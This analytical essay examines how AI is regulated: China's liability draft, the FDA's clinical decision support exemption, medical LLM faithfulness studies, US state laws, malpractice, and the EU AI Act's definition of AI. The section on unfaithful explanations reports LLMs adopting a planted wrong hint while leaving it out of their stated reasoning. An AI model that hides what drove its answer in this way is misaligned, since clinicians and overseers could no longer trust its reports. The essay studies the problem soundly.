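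China may tie liability to the SAE levels. A draft traffic law would make the carmaker responsible for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is engaged, according to Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*. The law would settle a question that American courts have left to juries, and would spare the driver a dispute over blame. It would also give carmakers a large financial stake in whether a system is classed as Level 2 or Level 3. Unless regulators check the label, a carmaker could avoid the new liability by selling the same software as Level 2 and telling the owner to keep watching the road.

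## Medical AI: whether a clinician can check the reasons

Under American law, the maker of a medical program may not have to deal with the medical regulator if the program only advises a doctor and the doctor can check the advice. Level 2 cars similarly stay outside the rules on automated driving because a person is supposed to be watching the road.

Makers of software that helps to diagnose or treat disease usually need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, because the legal definition of a medical device is wide enough to cover such software. In December 2016 Congress narrowed that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some "clinical decision support" software. This software takes a patient's details and suggests, for example, which drugs to consider.

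### The four criteria

To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of readings from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

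The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets the criteria in non-binding guidance that companies follow closely. The first two criteria concern data. A program that reads a mammogram is a device, while one that reads the radiologist's written report on the same mammogram may not be. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. The technique makes no difference, so a program that analyses a heart trace fails whether it uses a simple threshold or a neural network.

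The third criterion rules out software that advises patients directly or that gives a clinician one specific diagnosis or instruction instead of a set of options.

The fourth criterion, that a clinician can review the basis for the software's advice, comes closest to the dispute over machine reasoning. The FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it uses, and how its developers built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should also show anything relevant to the decision, including missing or unexpected data. Makers may use another method if it still allows that review.

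Criterion 4 is only partly a mechanism-based rule. It excludes no technique, but some are far easier to explain than others. Like the SAE levels for cars, it also depends on what the maker intends a human to do.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, and many people thought it too strict. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the present chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), describes the disclosures the guidance seemed to demand under Criterion 4 as "virtually impossible to meet". Companies could not tell how much they had to reveal to clinicians and how much they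 could keep as a trade secret.

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger report.

| Feature of the software | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
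| A single diagnosis or treatment | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a particular disease | Fails Criterion 3 | The FDA will not enforce its rules for some longer-range scores, but a prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours is still a device |
| Account of the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", in detail that suits the user |

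The first change matters less than it seems. In slides for a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency still counts under Criterion 4. The FDA had reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete some of the old wording about urgent decisions, which it had left in the January 6 text.

The second change has larger consequences. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, and thought a clinician was more likely to accept a single answer without looking further. The new version discusses automation bias mainly in connection with urgent decisions. It also leaves the maker to judge, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate, since a company that thinks its product qualifies does not have to ask the FDA before selling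 it.

The last change affects opaque software most. Under the old wording, makers of neural networks had to summarise the software's logic, which they might not know. The new wording asks for the general approach, and "We trained a neural network on hospital records" describes one, though the FDA still wants details of the data and the test results.

### One sepsis alert, three designs

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients can deteriorate within hours, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis early. Suppose three companies each sell a program that reads the records of patients on a ward and sounds an alarm.

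The first program uses a score that a nurse could work out in their head. A patient gets one point for taking at least 22 breaths a minute, one for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and one for confusion, and the alarm sounds at two points. The second is a neural network trained on several hundred thousand past admissions that displays only a probability, such as 0.83. The third is a language model that also reads the nurses' notes. It writes that the patient probably has sepsis and lists a fever, a recent operation and falling blood pressure as the reasons.

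The FDA would treat all three as devices. Its guidance gives a nearly identical example, software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" from a patient's records and alerts a clinician. Such software fails Criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnosis and Criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. The FDA's explanation does not rely on how the software works internally.

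A test of a real sepsis alarm supports this approach. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, supplied the alarm, which used logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The alarm missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it went off for 18% of all patients. Logistic regression is one of the simplest prediction methods, but a doctor still could not have learned how often the alarm failed by reading the formula. The researchers learned it by comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients.

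Criterion 4 separates the three designs only when the task is slower. Suppose the doctor instead uses the programs at a clinic appointment a month after the patient goes home, and they list ways to prevent another serious infection, such as a vaccine or a further blood test. The doctor has time to think, and the software offers options based on the medical record, so the only remaining question is whether the doctor can review the basis for those options.

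The score passes easily if the maker shows the points and cites the guideline behind them. The neural network might pass or fail, depending on what its maker discloses. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". If the maker disclosed all this, the same network could presumably pass.

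The language model looks like the best candidate of the three because it can write a plain-English explanation for every patient, citing the chart and the guidelines. Whether that should be enough depends on what "basis" means. If it means the evidence that supports a recommendation, the doctor can check the written reasons against the record regardless of how the model arrived at them, just as volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without looking inside Claude. But if "basis" means what actually led the software to its recommendation, as the phrase "variables that influenced" suggests, the written reasons qualify only if they accurately describe the model's own process.

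### When the written reasons are not the real ones

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In one experiment, they added a line to each question that named a wrong option as correct. GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the added line in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

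The automated search may have missed subtle mentions, but the result is still troubling for Criterion 4. A patient's chart often contains an earlier doctor's guess. If that guess is wrong and the model adopts it, the next doctor may read a persuasive medical argument that doesn't mention the guess. Checking each stated reason would not reveal the omission.

Other evidence of unfaithful reasons is weaker than it first appears. Afolabi and colleagues also removed the information matching each step of an explanation from the question, one piece at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But GPT-5 had got only eight questions wrong, so its correction rate is based on very few cases. All three models' overall accuracy also fell slightly when information was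 missing.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models, using 150 questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted these from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). The researchers take this as a sign that models find right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

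A simpler explanation is that diagnoses often have more evidence than they need. One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the model diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all three. Deleting the facial features didn't change the answer, so the researchers counted them as a reason the model had cited but not used. A good doctor might also have made the diagnosis from the heart defect alone. Removing one clue is less likely to change a well-supported diagnosis than a shaky guess, so even a model that reported its reasons honestly would score lower on its correct answers than on its wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how outputs respond to changes and cannot show what happens inside a model.

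Some of their other results concern safety more directly. When they reworded a question without changing its medical content, the most stable model kept its answer about 90% of the time and the least stable only about half the time. A patient is at risk if the diagnosis depends on how a nurse phrased a note, whether or not the process is called reasoning.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It scored ten models on their diagnoses and on their written reasoning, which scored well if it cited relevant patient data and matched the reasoning of an expert panel. The two scores stayed close together across 3,033 answers. The researchers conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis", but a model that reached the right diagnosis by association could still write a good justification for it. *A rubric landscape for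 evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. To find out whether the reasoning caused the answer, researchers have to change something and observe the effect, as in the hint experiment.

Newer models may report their reasons more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that work used only one kind of hint and only general-knowledge questions.

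### None of the other answers

The best-known test of whether models reason about medicine or match patterns is *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions. Six models answered both versions and wrote out their reasoning each time.

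| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, since the medicine is the same. But the altered version requires a model to rule out every specific option, whereas in the original it can pick the best one. People also tend to find questions like the altered ones harder, and the study had no human group for comparison. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, but the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts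 to six of them.

The study is weak evidence about how the models reach their answers and better evidence about their safety. In practice, clinicians do not have a list of options that is certain to include the right diagnosis, so a program that picks a wrong option when none fits is dangerous however it reaches its answers. The models also failed while writing out their reasoning, so asking for an explanation does not fix the problem.

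Later models do very well on ordinary exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. *GAPS* (2025) found that several models of that generation recalled and explained facts well but did worse as questions required more inference from uncertain evidence. Companies have since replaced these models, and much of the medical research published in 2026 tested systems that were a year old.

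### What people do with the advice

Criterion 4 assumes that a clinician who sees the basis for a recommendation can catch a bad one. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing trouble from short case descriptions and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index. Advice from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, but most clinicians did not recognize this as a sign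 of bad advice.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a larger gap among the public, after giving 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked.

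The three trials show that neither a model's exam score nor the presence of an explanation predicts how well a person will do with the model's help, so a regulator has to test the person and the software together. All three trials used written cases and older models, so they do not measure harm to real patients.

### Examining software like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that moves in this direction. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the agency was considering a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Nobody can test every conversation with a chatbot, just as medical schools cannot examine students on every case they will meet. The FDA therefore suggests testing a sample of skills, confirming the results in clinical settings and continuing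 to check the device after it goes on sale.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice about a poison ivy rash would need little evidence, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would need much more, even if the software added "talk to your doctor". The tests would cover emergencies, false confidence, reworded questions and long conversations. They would apply to the finished product, so a company could not rely on the underlying language model's exam scores. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA might compare the software with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", a lower standard than the attentive driver that Widen and Koopman propose for cars.

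This system would judge devices largely by their behaviour, but it would leave the 2016 exemption in place. A language model that wrote convincing reasons for doctors might still avoid the tests by meeting the exemption's four criteria.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, likes the idea because studies before launch are expensive. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts the agency will make this trade, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. Lenz also notes that the monitoring may need new legal powers. Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation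 of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves the question of authority open and stresses that it does not change policy. Comments closed on October 19, and AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### States that reserve decisions for people

The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors and therapists. Some states have used that power to keep certain decisions in human hands.

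Illinois passed the strictest of these laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Because the rule depends on who provides the therapy, a company cannot avoid the ban by showing that its chatbot helps patients as much as a therapist does. The ban protects people from untested products, but it would also deny people an effective one in places where therapists are scarce. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot that people happen to confide in may fall outside it.

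California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using titles, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed human is providing an AI system's medical advice. A chatbot may not use the title "Dr.", for example, and the boards that license health professionals can take action against a company that breaks the rule. Like the dispute over the name "Autopilot", the law concerns what customers believe, and it leaves the quality of the advice to other rules.

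Utah, by contrast, announced a trial in January 2026 in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A state programme lets Utah suspend some of its rules for companies testing AI. The trial covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the software can act alone.

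The trial rests on performance, but if doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Koopman and Widen apply the same kind of calculation to road deaths. For a drug that thousands of people take, that rate could mean dozens of mistakes, so the later checks matter more than the first 250. Utah can waive only its own laws, and the federal exemption for decision support does not cover software that deals directly with patients, because Criterion 3 requires a professional to receive the advice.

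### When a doctor follows or ignores the software

A doctor is liable for malpractice, a form of negligence, if a patient suffers harm because the care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have provided. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this rule to AI advice in 2019 and concluded that liability depends on whether the treatment was standard, and hardly at all on whether the software was right.

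| The software recommends | The doctor | If the patient is harmed, the doctor is |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | follows it | probably not liable |
| Standard care | rejects it and does something unusual | probably liable |
| Unusual care | follows it | probably liable |
| Unusual care | rejects it and gives standard care | probably not liable |

The last row applies even if the unusual advice was correct and would have saved the patient. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up much of its value. This should change if good software becomes part of normal practice, since ignoring it could then fall below the standard of care.

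Juries may not follow the table exactly. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer presented such cases to about 2,000 American adults. Participants judged doctors more favourably for following software that recommended standard care, but doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting a recommendation for unusual care. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient if AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. Patients' lawyers could therefore use a hospital's record of AI alerts as evidence.

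Patients can sue the hospital for choosing or using the software carelessly, or the maker for a defective product. A maker that relied on Criterion 4 can argue that it designed the software so that the doctor could check the advice, and the doctor didn't. Tesla made much the same argument about drivers. The doctor could reply that the written reasons looked sound but left out what drove the recommendation, and the hint experiments would support that reply. A court would need inspection evidence, or at least experiments on the same version of the software, to decide between them.

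Makers of software exempt from device regulation also miss out on a protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, which exempt software never goes through. Few AI companies lose much by this, because most medical AI reaches the market through a quicker process that generally doesn't block lawsuits either.

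Once Doctronic's software in Utah renews a prescription on its own, there is no doctor's decision for a jury to judge. The company has taken out malpractice insurance for the software, much as a doctor would.

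## The EU AI Act: defining AI by its capacity to infer

American regulators could write rules for driverless cars and medical software without defining AI, because they already had authority over vehicles and medical devices. The European Union wanted one law for AI in every industry, so it had to define AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. Its main duties apply to *high-risk AI systems*, those used for purposes that the Act lists as dangerous, including policing, hiring and school admissions. Their makers must test and document them, and design them so that people can oversee them.

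### A list of techniques

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft defined an AI system as software that was built with at least one technique listed in Annex I and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (such as expert systems), statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

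Nearly all software produces outputs that influence something, so the list had to separate AI from other software, and the mixed group covered a great deal of it. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, gives the example of an Excel sheet with a statistical formula in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*.

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, collected comments from 17 of them in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Most of those that discussed the definition found it too broad. Austria thought it would cover "almost any modern software code". Belgium pointed out that randomised medical trials use statistics too. Slovakia asked for one example of a real AI system that used only the techniques in the mixed group, and doubted that any existed. Portugal called the definition circular, because it defined AI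 by a list of AI techniques, and a technique counted as AI only if it was on the list. In the Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland said that the burden on ordinary automated processes could hold back innovation.

Sweden worried that a broad definition of AI would put heavy duties on simple police databases that follow fixed rules, because police work was on the high-risk list. The Czech government argued that such systems and basic statistical predictions do not pose risks similar to those of machine learning.

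The Czech argument is doubtful. France's welfare agency, CNAF, calculates payments using millions of lines of old code with rules written by people, and AlgorithmWatch found that this code could create debts that claimants did not owe. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme was simpler. It averaged a person's annual income over the year, treated the average as their actual income for each fortnight, and issued demands for repayment of benefits. It produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

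The governments also disagreed about what should replace the list. Denmark wanted to require autonomy, Spain proposed outputs "addressing ambiguity", and Poland suggested either autonomy or "unexplainability of processing". The unexplainability criterion would have given companies a reason to make their software easier to explain.

### How "infers" entered the text

The Commission itself did not always follow its draft. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the summer of 2021 Commission staff told public agencies that a system was AI only if humans did not influence its rules. That definition would have excluded expert systems, which were on the Commission's own list.

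AlgorithmWatch asked how the Act's definition of AI applied to software from Austria's employment agency, AMS, that scored unemployed people to help decide who got training. The score was a weighted combination of about a dozen facts, such as age, gender and nationality, and it discriminated against women. A Commission spokesperson said the software would probably count as AI because its weights came from a statistical analysis of past data, not from human choice. If officials had chosen the same weights themselves, the program would have given women the same scores but fallen outside the Act.

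In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU's negotiations, proposed a new definition in the *Presidency compromise text* (2021). An AI system would have to *infer* how to achieve its objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling", and would still have to use a technique from Annex I. The Council's *Progress report* (2021) explains that the change was meant to exclude traditional software.

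The verb "infer" probably came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that had published its own description of AI. Portugal had quoted that description in its comments. It describes AI systems as using "model inference to formulate options for outcomes" and working from "machine and/or human-based data and inputs". The Slovenian text repeats the second phrase exactly.

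Digital rights groups objected that the definition was now too narrow. AlgorithmWatch thought it would cover only machine learning and leave out the AMS software. That reading may be too pessimistic, because the text also mentioned modelling, which includes fitting weights to data. Daniel Leufer of Access Now warned that companies might switch to expert systems to avoid the Act. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, also objected in 2022 to proposals that would limit AI to "complex" machine learning or reasoning. She feared that this could leave systems without oversight, according to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*.

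Neither Leufer nor Bryson could measure how many companies would redesign their software. The replacement may work less well, so companies are most tempted to switch where simple rules do the job almost as well as machine learning.

The Czech government took over the negotiations in July 2022. Its draft required "a certain level of autonomy" and kept only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act*. The draft also removed the Commission's power to update the definition, though the Commission could still specify the techniques in more detail (Agence Europe, *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*). EU governments agreed on a similar text that December, summarised in Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). The employers' group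 BusinessEurope (2022) praised the new definition but still thought the Act would hold back the use of AI in Europe.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version dropped both the techniques and the verb "infer". It covered any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and generates outputs that influence its surroundings. This was close to a behaviour-based rule, but it would have covered payroll software.

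In November 2023 the OECD published a revised definition of an AI system, built around the word "infers". EU negotiators adopted it almost word for word when they settled the Act the following month. Copying the OECD helps companies that sell in several countries, but it also spreads any vagueness in the original. Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work. They think the OECD's revisions made the ambiguities worse.

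### The final definition, element by element

The final definition, in Article 3(1), has seven elements. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), also known as C(2025) 5053, interprets each of them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table applies the Commission's reading to a payroll program that deducts income tax from salaries.

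| Element | The Commission's reading | Does the payroll program qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Runs on a computer of any kind, even a quantum or biological one | Yes |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Can produce an output without a person controlling or specifying it exactly | Yes |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | May go on learning in use, but need not | Not required |
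| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that developers coded or that people can deduce from its behaviour | Yes |
| "infers" how to generate outputs | Derives its outputs through AI techniques | No |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Produces at least one of these | Yes, if a tax deduction is a decision |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Has an active effect on its surroundings | Yes, it changes what people are paid |

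Denmark had hoped that autonomy would separate AI from older software. But the Commission requires so little autonomy that a program qualifies if it works out a result from inputs someone types in. Only the inference requirement excludes a payroll program from the Act's definition of AI. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Poretschkin (2026) cites the law professor Philipp Hacker for the same conclusion.

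### Inference as a kind of reasoning

The Act explains inference in Recital 12. Recitals give lawmakers' reasons, and courts use them to interpret the articles, though they are not themselves binding. According to the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", the phrase from the Slovenian compromise. The recital also excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

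The Commission adds that its reading is consistent with ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. The standard defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", and a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. This definition is much broader than Recital 12. The payroll program starts from a fact (a salary) and a rule (a tax rate) and derives a conclusion (the tax due), so it infers in the standard's sense, though the recital excludes it.

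A chatbot company could not escape the Act's definition of AI by arguing that its product does not reason, even if Bender is right that language models are stochastic parrots. Under Recital 12, learning, reasoning *or* modelling is enough, and a language model learns from data whether or not it reasons. The Commission also lists language models that predict the next token as an example of machine learning. The definition is harder to apply to older and simpler programs.

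### Building a system and using it

The Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element of the definition may be present in only one of them. In its example of a spam filter, people label emails as spam or not spam during the building phase, and the system learns which features distinguish them. In the use phase, the system applies what it learned to new emails.

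The learning makes the filter an AI system, and it remains one even if its developers never update it again. Without updates, it may apply a fixed formula, much as the payroll program does. A regulator who has only the finished filter may be unable to tell whether a person or an algorithm chose the formula's numbers, and will need records of how the developers built the filter.

Recital 12 mentions two families of techniques that enable inference. The first is machine learning, which includes learning from labelled examples, finding groups in unlabelled data, and learning by trial and error. The Commission's examples include software that groups chemical compounds to find new drugs and a robot arm that learns to grasp objects.

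In the second family, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, human experts write down facts and rules, and the program combines them. Suppose a medical program has two rules: suspect meningitis if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, and recommend a spinal tap if meningitis is suspected. Given the two symptoms, the program recommends a spinal tap, although no single rule links the symptoms to the procedure. The Commission describes early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example.

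The Commission's guidelines count some expert systems as AI, even though people wrote every rule in them and Recital 12 excludes systems whose rules come solely from people. Large conventional programs combine rules in ways that their authors never spelled out, just as expert systems do, so this feature doesn't separate the two. With millions of lines of welfare code, it is almost unavoidable. The Commission also applies the distinction inconsistently, since the guidelines later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the ones that count as AI.

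### What the Commission leaves out

Some exclusions are easy to accept, such as a database that finds last month's customers, a spreadsheet, or a program that calculates the average answer in a survey. A dashboard that charts sales by region is also excluded because it describes the figures without recommending which products to promote.

The exclusion for mathematical optimisation is harder to defend. In one of the Commission's examples, machine learning predicts the traffic on a satellite network so that the operator can allocate power and bandwidth. In another, it approximates the behaviour of clouds to speed up a weather simulation. Both systems learn from data, so they seem to belong to the first family. The Commission excludes them because they only improve the performance of established methods. (It excludes some systems connected with linear and logistic regression on similar grounds,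 which matters most to lenders.)

The Commission accepts that these systems can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin finds this confusing, because under Recital 12 a system that infers does go beyond basic data processing. The Commission also suggests that long-established use may be a sign of basic data processing, which implies that software could stop counting as AI once it has been in use long enough. Engineers may know the faults of a method that has been used for a long time, but a wrong decision about someone's benefits is no less harmful when such a method produces it.

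### A chess program that does not count

Paragraph 48 of the guidelines excludes "classical heuristics", rules of thumb that find good answers when exact ones would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses *minimax*. The program considers each move it could make, each possible reply, each of its own next moves, and so on to a chosen depth. It gives each final position a score *V*, for example by counting the pieces, and then works backwards:

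- On its own turn, *V* = the highest score among the positions it can move to.
- On the opponent's turn, *V* = the lowest score among the positions the opponent can move to.

Suppose the program can capture a pawn or make a quiet move. If it captures the pawn, a careless reply leaves it one point ahead, but a good reply wins the program's queen and leaves it eight points behind. If it makes the quiet move, the opponent's best reply leaves the score level. The program compares −8 with 0 and makes the quiet move, even though nobody wrote a rule against capturing that pawn.

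This looks like a conclusion derived from premises, namely the rules of chess and the values of the pieces. In paragraph 39 the Commission itself lists "search and optimisation methods" in the logic- and knowledge-based family, and says that such systems can "reason" using operations such as searching. Minimax is a search method that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig teach in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that Sun and colleagues identify as one of the main sources of official definitions of AI.

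The Commission points out that the chess program needs no "prior learning from data". Traditional expert systems don't need it either, so if that were enough to exclude a system, the Act would not cover most of the second family.

The Commission also says that heuristic methods may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn. That is fair, since a chess program cannot do anything else, but it can be extremely good at chess. Deep Blue used a refined form of minimax to beat Kasparov. Stockfish, a free chess program, could beat any human long before 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. On the Commission's reading, this upgrade turned Stockfish from ordinary software into an AI system. (Developers of both programs also tuned some of the numbers automatically, so a lawyer could argue that people did not define the rules "solely" by themselves.)

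The exclusion covers a whole class of methods, not just harmless uses such as chess programs. Suppose a city assigns children to schools with a program that searches through possible allocations and scores each one using weights that officials chose for distance, siblings and parents' preferences. Assigning people to schools is on the Act's high-risk list. Under paragraph 39 of the guidelines, the program is an AI system and its maker has the full set of duties, but under paragraph 48 the maker has none. Parents who challenged an allocation could ask a court to disregard paragraph 48, since the guidelines are not binding.

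### Excluded because of performance

Paragraph 49 covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission accepts that such systems may technically use machine learning but excludes them "due to [their] performance". Its examples include predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and a shop's demand from its past sales.

This exception depends on a system's behaviour, although the Act defines AI by its mechanism, and read literally it has strange results. If a company trained a large neural network to forecast a shop's sales, and its forecasts were no better than the average of past sales, the network would fall outside the Act because it works badly. The same software would be an AI system in a second shop if it did better than the average there. The company would also have to test the software before it could know whether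 the Act applied.

The problem is more serious when a poor prediction can harm someone. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. If a European court treated that formula as a basic statistical rule, a program like COMPAS could fall outside the Act because its predictions were no better than the formula's.

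The Commission probably did not intend this. All its examples use averages or similarly trivial methods, and a court could limit the paragraph to software that works that way. The exclusion would then depend on the method again, and the reference to performance would add nothing.

### Technology-neutral or structural

Denmark had asked for a "technology-neutral" law, and Poretschkin describes the final definition as technology-neutral. It is neutral in the sense that Article 3(1) names no technique, so the definition can cover future inventions and no one has to keep a list up to date.

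Poretschkin also calls inference a "structural criterion", meaning that whether a system infers depends on how its process for turning inputs into outputs was developed. On this reading, a system infers if data at least partly shaped that process, but not if developers specified all of it in advance. The paper then grades how much influence the data had. A definition can use this criterion to separate systems that infer from those that don't and still be neutral among the techniques that infer.

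The structural reading fits machine learning well, but Poretschkin's framework deliberately leaves aside logic- and knowledge-based systems, the second family in Recital 12. If inference always required data to shape the system, that family would be almost empty.

Technology neutrality could also mean that software with the same effects gets the same treatment, however it works. The definition is not neutral in this sense, because the Act would cover the AMS score or not depending on who chose its weights, and would begin to cover Stockfish when its developers changed how it evaluates positions. Article 3(1) classifies software by how it works, though it is worded more generally than the list it replaced.

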